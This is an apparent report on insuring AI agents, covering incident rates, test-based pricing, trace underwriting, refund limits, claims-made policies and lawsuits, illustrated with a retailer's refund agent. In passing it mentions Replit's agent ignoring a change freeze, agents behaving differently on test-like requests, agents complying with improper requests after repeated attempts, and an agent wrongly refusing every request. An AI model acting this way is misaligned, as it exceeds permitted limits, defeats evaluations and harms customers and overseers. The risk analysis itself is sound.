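The most frequent kinds of failure may also not be the most expensive. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, classified 357 incidents reported between about April 2025 and March 2026. According to her account in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), harmful outputs were a small share of the total but a disproportionately large share of the most severe cases. Multiplying an average frequency by an average cost would hide this difference between kinds of failure.

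Insurers have good claims data on one part of the problem, which is how AI changes cyberattacks. The cyber insurer Coalition drew on more than 110,000 policyholders for its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), but cyberattacks are a different risk from the refund agent's own mistakes.

### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to measure AI incidents relative to usage, much as road safety statistics measure deaths per mile driven. No equivalent count exists for AI, so they compared the growth rates of incidents and usage instead. They built an index for each, setting every data series to 1 in 2023.

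The incident index averages four series: publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on model access, which has double weight.

Between 2023 and 2025 incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%. Over two years incidents therefore rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold:

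(2 × 2) ÷ (4.5 × 4.5) = about 0.2

On this measure, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, each time leaving out one or two series, and it fell in 44 of them. In the exception, they had removed both lawsuits and publicly reported incidents, leaving only company disclosures, which have patchy data for 2023.

They acknowledge that this proves little. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend. The incident index combines harms that occurred, harms that companies prevented and harms alleged in court. Most of the usage is by consumers, while the report is about businesses, which seldom disclose their failures. The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute failure rate or the size of losses.

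Under-reporting may be the most serious of these problems. As AI becomes ordinary, each mistake is less newsworthy, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this effect outweighs the extra attention AI receives. If the share of incidents that are recorded had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, under-reporting would explain the whole improvement. A drop that large in two years seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still explain part of it.

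The only comparison within one company is much less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of moderation to messages fell by only about 12%. Better detection could explain some of the rise in moderation, but an insurer judging whether AI is rapidly becoming safer should still give this result some weight alongside the 80%.

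AIUC, the insurance agency where Trout and three of the co-authors work, produced the index. The doubts it published are a good reason to trust the arithmetic, but also to avoid discounting a premium by 80%.

### A premium formula based on tests

Because the loss record is so thin, Trout and colleagues propose to use tests in its place. Their schematic formula is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

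The first three terms give the expected loss, and the next three adjust it. The table lists invented figures for these terms in the retailer's case.

| Term | Where the number comes from | Retailer |
|---|---|---:|
| Severity | Past incidents, similar losses without AI, and red teaming | €5,000 |
| Probability | Performance evaluations, until there are enough claims | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exposure | Volume of AI use | 1 million actions |
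| System specifications | How independently the agent acts, and its safeguards | × 0.8 |
| Sector | How costly mistakes are in this line of business | × 0.9 |
| Accumulation loading | The chance of many policyholders claiming together | × 1.2 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's choice | 10% |

The expected loss is €50,000. The three adjustments reduce it to €43,200, and the margin brings the premium to €48,000.

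A red team would try to trick the agent into sending the largest refund it can, which helps to show how expensive a failure could be. A performance evaluation would estimate how often the agent fails by giving it thousands of ordinary requests and counting the mistakes. Insurers can also use older claims to estimate severity, since a customer suffers much the same harm whether a chatbot or an employee leaks their data.

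The adjustments depend more on judgement. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. For AI systems, they would reward a defence that blocks a whole class of attack by design more than one that tries to recognise attacks.

An insurer that applies the formula literally could count a safeguard twice. If the agent's output filter was on during the performance evaluation, the measured failure rate already reflects the filter, and a further discount for it would make the premium too low. The discount makes sense only for safeguards that were not part of the evaluation, such as an employee who reviews large refunds.

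The formula also omits running costs, which would take about 35% of the premium at Atradius's expense ratio. Adding them to the 10% margin would raise the retailer's premium from €48,000 to about €79,000, not including the cost of testing the agent.

These three adjustments matter fairly little compared with the failure rate. If each could reasonably lie anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25, the highest premium would be nearly five times the lowest, but an insurer could easily be wrong about the failure rate by a factor of a hundred.

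### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that the developer runs 3,000 independent trials of the refund agent and finds no serious failure. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. For a failure rate p and n trials, this means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives a value of p close to 3/n. With 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

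Allianz's *AI Risk* points out that even a small error rate produces many incidents when a business uses a system at scale. The test is consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million actions and, at €5,000 each, would cost the retailer €5 million a year. It is also consistent with a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would cost €50,000.

| True rate of serious failure | Expected losses per year | Chance of passing all 3,000 trials |
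|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | €5 million | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | €500,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | €50,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €5,000 | 99.7% |

The middle rows are a problem for an insurer. An agent that costs the retailer €500,000 a year would pass the test about three times in four, so a pass does little to distinguish it from one that costs €50,000.

An insurer would normally base its price on the likely failure rate, not the upper bound. If it started by assuming that every possible failure rate was equally likely, the clean test would give it an estimate of about 1 in 3,000, or €1.7 million a year. That is still far too high for an agent whose true rate is 1 in 100,000. With records on many similar agents, the insurer could make a better estimate by starting from their typical rate, much as a trade credit insurer starts from the default rate for a buyer's grade, but AI insurers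 do not yet have those records.

More trials would narrow the range, but the developer would need about 300,000 without a serious failure to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000. Software can generate the requests cheaply, but each response also has to be checked. At one minute each, human reviewers would need 5,000 hours, for a policy with expected claims of €50,000. An automated checker would be much cheaper, but its errors could easily outnumber the failures it was meant to detect.

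The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer writes 100 different requests and runs each 30 times, it gets 3,000 results but tests only 100 situations. If the agent responds to each request the same way every time, the upper bound on the share of situations it gets wrong would be about 3%, thirty times the earlier bound.

The insurer also needs to know about every test the developer ran. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a single test. A developer that could run the test ten times and submit only the best result would have a 40% chance of showing the insurer a result with no failures.

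The same 3,000 trials can be enough to price common mistakes, such as wrong refunds, even though they are far too few to price the failures that might lead to a lawsuit. If 30 of the trials end in a wrong refund, the estimated rate is 1%, and the 95% range runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%. On a million refunds a year averaging €40 each, that means annual losses of €400,000, with a range of about €270,000 to €570,000. An insurer could work with that range, which probably explains why performance guarantees came to market before broader AI cover.

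### Pricing from the agent's own records

Once the agent is in use, its records cover many more trials than a developer could afford to run. If it takes a million actions a year and fails seriously in 1 of every 100,000, the records should show about ten serious failures a year, provided the retailer notices them.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to price cover from these records, called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the sequence of messages and tool calls an agent produces while carrying out a task. The unit of insurance is an episode, which is one task for one customer together with its trace. The price of covering the same AI model may therefore differ by customer and task.

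The method first sorts every action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on five features: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a resulting loss could be traced to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other four, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The score for the whole trace combines the average action score with the scores of the worst actions.

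The last step turns this score into money, using the customer's assets and the policy terms:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × the insured part of the loss

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is a discount for losses that would be hard to attribute to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. The insured part is the loss above the deductible, up to the limit. Apart from v, these are essentially the terms of a trade credit calculation, with 1 − ρ as the insured percentage.

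For example, take a refund episode with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a €5,000 loss, a €1,000 deductible, a €10,000 limit, an attribution factor of 0.8 and a 10% share for the retailer. The expected claim is

0.00001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × €4,000 = about €0.03

or roughly €29,000 over a million episodes. The premium then adds a percentage for costs and a further charge based on the worst 5% of outcomes.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes. Charging every customer the same price for the same product gave an average error of $17,700 per episode, which the method cut to $569. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial firms received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. The overcharged customers would be the first to drop cover, which is the adverse selection that whole-turnover policies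 exist to prevent.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' own rules generated the losses in the simulation, and a method with the same information as those rules ought to predict their results well. Experts who reviewed 300 of the loss estimates accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible. The review does not show that insurers would have paid those amounts, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there are no closed claims on AI agents yet to check the estimates against.

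The evidence from real traces is weaker. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637, which means it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of data reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because an underwriter can explain it to a customer or claims adjuster, and the loss in accuracy is small. But neither score comes close to identifying failed runs reliably.

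A score developed on coding agents may also need changes before an insurer uses it for the retailer. Xu and colleagues note that a coding agent that takes many drastic actions is often in trouble, whereas a customer service agent may fail because its rules prevent it from acting. An insurer that used the coding score unchanged might rate a refund agent that wrongly refused every request as exceptionally safe.

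Xu and colleagues also prove that the number of episodes an insurer needs to price an agent this way grows with the number of features required to describe a trace. It also grows with the fourth power of the largest possible loss, if the differences in expected claims between episodes stay the same, so doubling that loss would require sixteen times as many episodes. An agent that only issues refunds, with a firm maximum on each, might therefore build up a usable record, while a general-purpose agent with wide permissions might never repeat itself often enough. They conclude that an insurer should cover an agent only in a defined role.

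### From the test to real use

Even a good estimate of last quarter's failure rate may not apply to next quarter's agent. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete unaided is doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The retailer would probably give a more capable agent harder work, so a better model could easily bring larger losses. Trout and colleagues also cite research in which agents' capabilities improved faster than their reliability, meaning their consistency, robustness and predictability.

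The requests can change as well as the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad assessment of general-purpose AI summarized by the law firm Hogan Lovells, identifies a gap between how systems perform in tests and in real-world use. A developer testing the refund agent will tend to write clear, complete and honest requests, whereas customers attach the wrong receipt, change their minds halfway through, or ask about two orders in one message. The developer could draw test cases from the retailer's real correspondence, but this would help a good deal only with the kinds of request the retailer has already received.

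Even a realistic test may measure the wrong thing. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes a study by the Willis Research Network and Rutgers Business School that found high accuracy did not guarantee an AI assistant was trustworthy in business use. An agent could calculate nearly every refund correctly and still send customers' addresses to strangers.

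Attackers are a harder problem, because they do not choose requests at random. If one phrasing in 100,000 caused the agent to approve any refund, it would cost the retailer very little in ordinary use. But a fraudster who found it would use it thousands of times and tell other people, and the failure rate would rise sharply without any change to the agent. Red teaming may find the phrasing first, but it does not produce a failure frequency to put in the formula. Trout and colleagues add that an agent that at first refuses an improper request will often comply by about the tenth attempt, so a test of single messages would miss the weakness.

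A performance evaluation is also reliable only if the agent treats test requests like real ones. If the agent works differently when a request is unusually tidy or comes from an obviously invented customer, the measured failure rate will not apply in use. The developer could check for this by slipping test requests into the agent's live work and comparing the results.

### Driverless cars

The failures of driverless cars such as Waymo's are much easier to measure. Miles are a natural unit of exposure. An injury crash is a definite event that somebody outside the company usually notices. Human drivers provide a benchmark, and motor insurers know from decades of claims what a crash costs.

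The counts can also be large enough that chance matters much less. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has had 200 injury crashes in 300 million miles. Random variation in a count of that size is about 14% either way, whereas the refund agent's 3,000 clean trials were consistent with costs that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

Some of the earlier difficulties also apply to the fleet. Its operator would change the software, so the 300 million miles would not all come from the current version, and miles on familiar city streets are weaker evidence about a new city or a motorway. But one company controls the whole fleet and its cars all do the same job, while refund agents from the same developer may have different instructions, permissions and customers at every retailer.

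Even 300 million miles would not be enough to measure the rate of fatal accidents precisely. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so we would expect them to have three or four over that distance. If the driverless fleet had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound on its rate would still be about 1 per 100 million miles, hardly below the human average. An insurer could price the fleet's injury crashes from the record, but it would need to rely partly on judgement to price deaths, which can lead to the largest claims.

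## Can an insurer limit its exposure to an AI system as it limits its exposure to a buyer?

An insurer that cannot tell how often a system will fail may still be able to limit what each failure costs it. Trade credit insurers do this with the credit limit. Even if the manufacturer's insurer had badly misjudged the Spanish distributor's finances, it would have owed no more than €135,000. It could set that maximum in advance because an invoice has a stated amount and a due date, which a mistake by an AI agent may not have.

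### What to count

An insurer needs a unit of exposure before it can set a limit or charge by volume. Trout and colleagues prefer the volume of AI use to revenue or headcount. They would count either the calls a company makes to a model or the tokens the model processes (fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that it reads and writes). The table compares five possible measures, based on inferences from how the systems work.

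| Measure | What it predicts best | Who can observe it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The size of the business, and perhaps how much a claimant will demand | Auditors and tax authorities | AI use can grow tenfold while revenue stays flat |
| Users | How many people could receive bad advice or have their data leaked | The deployer | Registered accounts, active users and casual visitors give different totals |
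| Tokens | How much work the model does | The model provider, which bills for them | A wordier model uses more tokens for the same task, and a deployer can move traffic to a second provider |
| Actions | How often the agent could make an operational mistake | The deployer or developer, from logs | One logged action may refund one order or five hundred |
| Money moved | The largest direct financial loss | The bank or payment processor | Vouchers may not count as payments, and advice moves no money at all |

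Token counts are the easiest of these measures to verify and among the least useful. A law firm's summarizing tool might process a billion tokens a month but be unable to pay anyone, while a retailer's refund agent processes 50 million and pays out $300,000. With a per-token premium, the law firm would pay twenty times as much as the retailer. If the refund agent's developer switched to a model that reasons at greater length, the retailer's premium might triple even though its refunds had not changed.

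Counting actions is better if the insurer gives a payment more weight than a search of the order history. Measuring the money moved is better still for refunds, but the total would be zero for a chatbot like Air Canada's, which only answered questions.

An insurer could measure its exposure to refund losses by the amount of money the agent moves, to losses from advice by the number of conversations, and to data leaks by the number of customer records the agent can open. Someone would have to check these figures, though, and on a small policy that could easily cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. Small retailers will therefore probably keep paying premiums based on revenue for some time.

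### Usage data from the companies that run the models

If the manufacturer under-declares its sales, the insurer may discover this from the manufacturer's accounts. A deployer's logs may be the only record of its AI use, apart from any held by the model provider or the cloud company that runs the software. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get usage data from these companies, much as some motor insurers collect driving data from a device in the car. Light users would then no longer subsidize heavy users through their premiums.

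The provider could report much more than volume. It can see whether its content filters are on and how often they block a request. It may also see which tools an agent calls, how often the agent takes high-impact actions such as payments, and whether required human approvals take place. Summary data on the agent's answers could show that its job is changing. An insurer that had priced cover for the retailer's agent to handle refunds would want to know if a tenth of its conversations were now about product safety.

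Cyber insurers already have such partnerships with large cloud companies. For AI, Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely first on frequent audits and later on provider data.

One obstacle is that the provider may not know the retailer exists. The provider deals with the developer, and it sees requests from all the developer's retailers mixed together unless the developer labels them by customer. If the developer splits its traffic between two providers, neither sees all of it, and if it runs an open model on its own servers, no provider sees any.

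Privacy is another obstacle. Customers give the agent their names, addresses and complaints to get a refund, and European data protection law restricts what companies may do with that information. Reporting only counts and categories avoids most of the problem but is less informative. For example, a provider can report that the agent issued 400 refunds on Tuesday without knowing how many were wrong.

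The companies may also have commercial reasons to refuse. The agent's instructions and its pattern of tool use reveal how the developer's product works. The provider might worry that a record of warning signs it passed to an insurer could help a claimant show that it knew of a problem. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations for fear of creating evidence of negligence. Suppliers with trade credit insurance report late payers because their own cover depends on it. A model provider has no obligation to the retailer's insurer, so it would need some other reason to help, such as a belief that insurance will increase AI sales.

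A cruder method avoids most of these difficulties. The insurer could ask the retailer for its payment processor's monthly statement, which shows how much the agent refunded and contains no conversations. The processor has no stake in how well the agent performs. To check the volume of AI use, the insurer could ask for the AI provider's bill, which the provider has little reason to understate because it wants to be paid.

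### A credit line for refunds

Suppose the retailer opens an American website. Its agent there may refund at most $200 per case and $20,000 a day, and staff who compare refunds with returned goods catch any error within three days. The most the retailer can lose on wrong refunds before it stops the error is

$20,000 × 3 = $60,000

With an insured percentage of 90%, the insurer pays at most $54,000 and the retailer bears $6,000. The insurer in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how firms adopt AI, similarly pays a fixed share of a firm's operational losses above a deductible, up to a policy limit.

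In trade credit, exposure is the rate of sales multiplied by the time buyers take to pay. Here it is similarly the rate of refunds multiplied by the time staff take to notice a mistake. If staff took 30 days instead of three, the maximum would be $600,000. A buyer's 60 days are set in its contract with the seller, but the three days depend on the retailer's diligence, so the insurer would want to write the three days into the policy, for example by covering only the refunds from the first three days of an error. Trade credit insurers do something similar when they stop covering deliveries to a buyer whose payments are too long overdue.

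The ceiling holds only if the payment system enforces it. An agent could ignore an instruction not to exceed $20,000, as Replit's agent ignored Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes. Red teaming can help estimate how much an attacker might extract, but a limit in the payment system also works against attacks the red team never thought of, as long as the agent cannot change the limit.

The definition of a day matters too. An error that lasts from Monday evening to Thursday evening spans four calendar days, so the agent could pay out $80,000. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period would keep the total to $60,000.

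Small, repeated errors are harder to contain. If the agent wrongly approved two $200 refunds a day and nobody noticed for six months, the retailer would lose about $73,000, more than the supposed maximum of $60,000. Two bad refunds a day are harder to spot than a sudden surge because they can pass for ordinary business. The $60,000 limit also applies only to a single incident, so the insurer would need an annual limit as well.

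Even with these conditions, the credit line makes the agent much easier to insure. Suppose the insurer thinks the chance of a full $60,000 loss is between 1% and 20% a year. Its expected claims are then between $540 and $10,800. The range is wide, but an insurer that guessed wrong would lose thousands of dollars rather than millions.

After Christmas, the retailer might owe customers $50,000 a day in refunds, and staff would have to handle the $30,000 above the agent's limit. The retailer would then ask for a higher limit, as a seller does when a good customer places a large order.

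A more elaborate version could use the allowance more efficiently. Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes software that sets a cautious price for each action before the agent takes it and deducts that price from a reserve budget. If the remaining budget is too small, the software substitutes a safer action or escalates the decision. The retailer's $20,000 allowance is a simple form of this, in which each refund reduces the allowance by its face value. A finer system could deduct more for a refund to a customer who had already claimed five times that month.

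### The same agent with no ceiling

Suppose a customer asks the same agent whether a heater is safe to leave on overnight. The agent says it is, the heater starts a fire, and the customer suffers severe burns. The answer used perhaps a hundred tokens and moved no money, so the limits on refunds had no effect on it.

If a court awards the customer $5 million and the retailer's liability policy has a limit of $1 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the retailer owes the other $4 million. If the retailer can pay only $1.5 million before it goes out of business, the customer never receives the other $2.5 million. Many liability policies also count legal costs towards the limit. Under such a policy, a defence that cost $300,000 would leave only $700,000 of cover for the customer's award.

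Defamation has no natural limit either. The agent might tell shoppers that a rival's heaters are counterfeit, and the damage would depend on how many people heard this and what they did next. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Wolf River Electric is seeking at least $110 million from Google over statements in its AI Overviews. A remark in a private conversation would probably do much less harm than one at the top of a search page, but an agent that repeated it to thousands of shoppers could still do a lot of harm.

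A policy limit and a credit limit both cap what the insurer pays, but a credit limit also helps contain the loss itself. The manufacturer knows it has €150,000 of cover on the distributor, so it can stop shipping when unpaid invoices reach that amount. The retailer cannot stop a fire when the damage reaches its $1 million policy limit, so that limit only determines how the loss is divided between the insurer and others.

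The retailer could reduce the danger by having the agent pass every safety question to a person. It could not give the agent a budget for advice as it can for refunds, because nobody knows, when the agent gives an answer, how much that answer will cost. *Insuring Every Action* contrasts agents with chatbots that may answer a question "without external consequence". Many answers have no such consequence, but Jake Moffatt bought an airline ticket in reliance on what a chatbot told him.

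Even the most an insurer would have to pay can depend on how a court counts claims. Liability policies often have a limit per claim and a limit per year, with an aggregation clause that treats related losses as a single claim. Suppose the retailer's policy pays up to $250,000 per claim and $1 million per year, after a $10,000 deductible on each claim. The table shows what the insurer would pay if the agent gave the same wrong answer to many customers.

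| Customers' losses | Insurer pays if this is one claim | Insurer pays if each customer is a separate claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 customers lose $100,000 each | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 400 customers lose $5,000 each | $250,000 | Nothing |

Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies should state what makes losses related, for example whether similar false answers caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss. The trade credit insurer needs such a clause less, because all the distributor's unpaid invoices count against one credit limit.

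### When to withdraw cover

The manufacturer's insurer can withdraw the distributor's limit for future deliveries when other suppliers report late payments. An AI insurer would need an equally useful warning. Several events might justify action:

- a new performance evaluation finds many more wrong refunds than the last one;
- another retailer reports losses from the same agent;
- somebody publishes a phrasing that defeats the agent's safeguards;
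- the retailer's staff start overruling the agent much more often;
- the model provider replaces the model underneath the agent.

A report of trouble from another retailer using the same agent is the closest to what trade credit insurers use, and an insurer that covers several such retailers would be well placed to receive it. A rise in wrong refunds is also a fair warning that more will follow. But neither gives much warning of a rare and severe failure, such as a single dangerous answer about a heater, and the insurer may first learn of one through a lawsuit.

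False alarms would be common. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, ten of which are about to fail badly, and its test catches eight of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test would flag about 58 agents, about 50 of them sound. An insurer that withdrew cover from all 58 would be cancelling too readily, as the insurer can in Yang, Bakshi and Chen's model of trade credit.

The mistake could do more harm to a deployer than to a seller. When the manufacturer loses its cover on the distributor, it can keep the parts in its warehouse while it looks for another customer. If the retailer's agent handles 3,000 conversations a day and an employee can handle 60, the retailer would need 50 people the next morning to replace it. A retailer that had kept its customer service team could manage for a while, but one that had dismissed the team would have to run the agent uninsured or leave its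 customers without answers. In a hospital, switching off a system at short notice might itself put patients at risk.

A longer notice period would give the retailer time to find a replacement, but the insurer would remain exposed until it ended. With 30 days' notice, the insurer would cover another 90,000 conversations with an agent it no longer trusted.

An insurer would therefore do better to restrict what the agent may do than to withdraw all of its cover. It could lower the refund limit from $200 to $50, require the agent to refer safety questions to staff, or require the developer to restore the previous version. This resembles the mixed contract in Yang, Bakshi and Chen's model, under which the insurer can withdraw only part of the cover.

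Xu and colleagues propose making such decisions one action at a time. The contract would specify in advance when the software should let an action through, send it for review, run it in an isolated copy of the system, or stop it. Their rule is to intervene when doing so reduces expected claims by more than it costs. Suppose reviewing a $200 refund costs $3. If the refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, a perfect reviewer saves $2 on average, so the review is not worthwhile. At a 5% chance, the reviewer saves $10 on average, so it is.

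This kind of control works well for payments because the software can hold a payment while someone checks it. It works less well for conversations because customers expect an answer within seconds.

If an AI agent is already causing harm, someone has to find the fault and isolate the system or restore a safe version. Sending an engineer to do this may protect the insurer better than cancelling cover. Trout and colleagues want insurers to have specialists ready, as cyber insurers do with their 24-hour hotlines, but they describe the technical side of such a service for AI as still at an early stage.

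### Claims over old answers

Withdrawing cover does not end the insurer's exposure to what the agent has already said. A trade credit insurer that withdraws a limit also remains exposed to deliveries already made, but the seller can list the invoices, and most fall due within weeks. At 3,000 conversations a day, the retailer's agent would have had about 1.1 million in its first year. None has an amount or a due date, and a customer might not act on what she read about a heater until the following winter.

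Liability insurers handle late claims by choosing between two kinds of policy. An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy period, whenever the victim sues. A claims-made policy pays for claims first made during the policy period. It can cover claims over earlier mistakes, but only mistakes made after a retroactive date stated in the policy. Testudo's AI policy works on a claims-made basis, since it covers lawsuits filed while it is in force.

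Suppose the agent gives its advice about the heater in March 2027, the fire happens in April 2027, and the customer sues in February 2029. Each policy runs for a calendar year.

| Policy held by the retailer | Does it cover the 2029 lawsuit? |
|---|---|
| Occurrence policy for 2027 | Yes, because the fire happened in 2027 |
| Claims-made policy for 2027 only | No |
| Claims-made policy for 2027 with three extra years to report claims | Yes |
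| Claims-made policy for 2029, retroactive date 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Claims-made policy for 2029, retroactive date 1 January 2029 | No |

Claims-made cover gives an insurer some of the protection that a trade credit insurer gets from cancellable limits. By early 2028 the insurer has seen most of the claims that its 2027 policy will pay. If they are worse than expected, it can raise the price or decline to renew, and it is not responsible for lawsuits that arrive later.

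Without new cover, the retailer must pay the late claims itself. An insurer is most likely to leave after bad news about the agent, which is also when another insurer would insist on a new retroactive date or exclude the known problem. The retailer can often get extra time to report claims, called an extended reporting period, usually for an additional premium, but it may run out before the last claim arrives.

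Many claims-made policies also let the policyholder report an event that might lead to a claim, and the insurer then treats any later lawsuit as if it had arrived during that policy period. This would help if the retailer heard about the fire in 2027, but not if nobody had yet noticed the harmful answer among 1.1 million conversations.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. That right normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A three-year extended reporting period would cover only part of that time.

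Claims-made cover also does not remove uncertainty about the size of a claim. An insurer notified of a lawsuit in 2029 may not know until 2032 how much it will pay, and must hold money for the claim in the meantime.

### What the courts have yet to decide

A trade credit insurer rarely has to ask whether a buyer legally owes an undisputed invoice, but with AI harms, liability is often the main question. Suppose an insurer estimates that a policyholder has a 10% to 60% chance of losing a wrongful death case, with a likely award of $2 million to $20 million. The expected cost of the case then ranges from $200,000 to $12 million, a sixtyfold difference, and the insurer still has to estimate how often such cases will arise.

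The largest group of such cases is in California. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December.

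Coordination lets one court handle the questions the cases share, but it does not answer them. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

Two other cases show how different the legal questions can be. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). This resembles the heater example because the alleged harm came from following the advice. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a third person caused the harm. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had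 no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A ruling for OpenAI there might do little to help it in the epilepsy case.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false statements about safety, and their examples of harm range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. If the courts reach different answers, an insurer would need a different estimate for each state.

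An insurer should be careful about applying these cases to the retailer, because they concern a company that built its own model and offered it directly to the public. If the retailer's agent gives dangerous advice, the retailer may blame the developer, and Rosanes expects developers to reply that their customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. The retailer's insurer therefore has to estimate both the total liability and its policyholder's share.

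In Europe the law on injuries is about to become clearer. The EU updated its 1985 rules on defective products in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains, and member states must put the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, as the manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If a defect in the agent causes physical injury, psychological harm or the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, the manufacturer must compensate the victim even if it was not careless, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract.

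For the heater fire, this would probably make the agent's developer easier to hold liable than the retailer, which only uses the agent to serve its customers. It would also change what the developer's insurer has to estimate, because the victim would no longer have to prove fault but would still have to show that the agent was defective. It is far from clear whether one dangerous answer in 100,000 makes an agent defective. The revised directive also removes an option in the 1985 rules that let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect. An insurer may find it easier to predict who will pay for an injury in Europe but harder to estimate how much the most expensive defect could cost.

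The directive does not cover purely financial losses. A European customer in Moffatt's position would have to rely on national law or a contract, and companies are already using contracts to pass such losses on to customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their banking credentials will be responsible for any money the agent loses.

The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls to replace it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in late October over whether to bring such rules back. Until they agree, an insurer that covers the retailer's agent in several EU countries will have to judge country by country whether a customer can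 recover money lost through bad advice.

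## What happens when one cause produces many claims?

An insurer can price every policy fairly and cap its payout, and still be ruined if too many policyholders claim in the same year. Trade credit insurers face this danger in every recession, when thousands of buyers stop paying for the same reason. Their main defence is the contractual right to withdraw cover for future deliveries. They used it widely in 2008–09 and again in early 2020, and both times governments stepped in to replace or protect the cover.

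### The financial crisis

Claims on British credit insurance policies rose 40% in 2008, from £257 million to £360 million, according to Association of British Insurers figures cited by the Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT, 2009). Insurers reacted quickly, and in a survey of manufacturers early the next year, 72% said cover had become harder to get. During the financial crisis, trade credit insurers withdrew an average of 20% of their cover and raised premiums by 24%, according to an official study of a later British rescue, *Evaluation of the Trade Credit Reinsurance (TCR) scheme* (Meiske, Johnson and colleagues, 2023).

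The head of Euler Hermes in Britain said that two out of three of its British clients submitted a claim in 2009 (Accountancy Age, *Only £18m of £5bn trade credit war chest used*). An insurer that had left every limit in place would have paid much more.

But a cut in cover also affects sound companies. A supplier that loses its cover on a customer can stop selling to it, demand cash in advance, or carry the risk itself. Paying in advance may leave a sound customer short of money for wages, and a supplier that carries the risk may fail if the customer does. The ESRB cites an estimate by the economist Koen van der Veer that the withdrawal of credit insurance caused 5% to 9% of the fall in world exports during the crisis. That is a lot for a product that covers a modest share of trade, though most of the fall had other causes.

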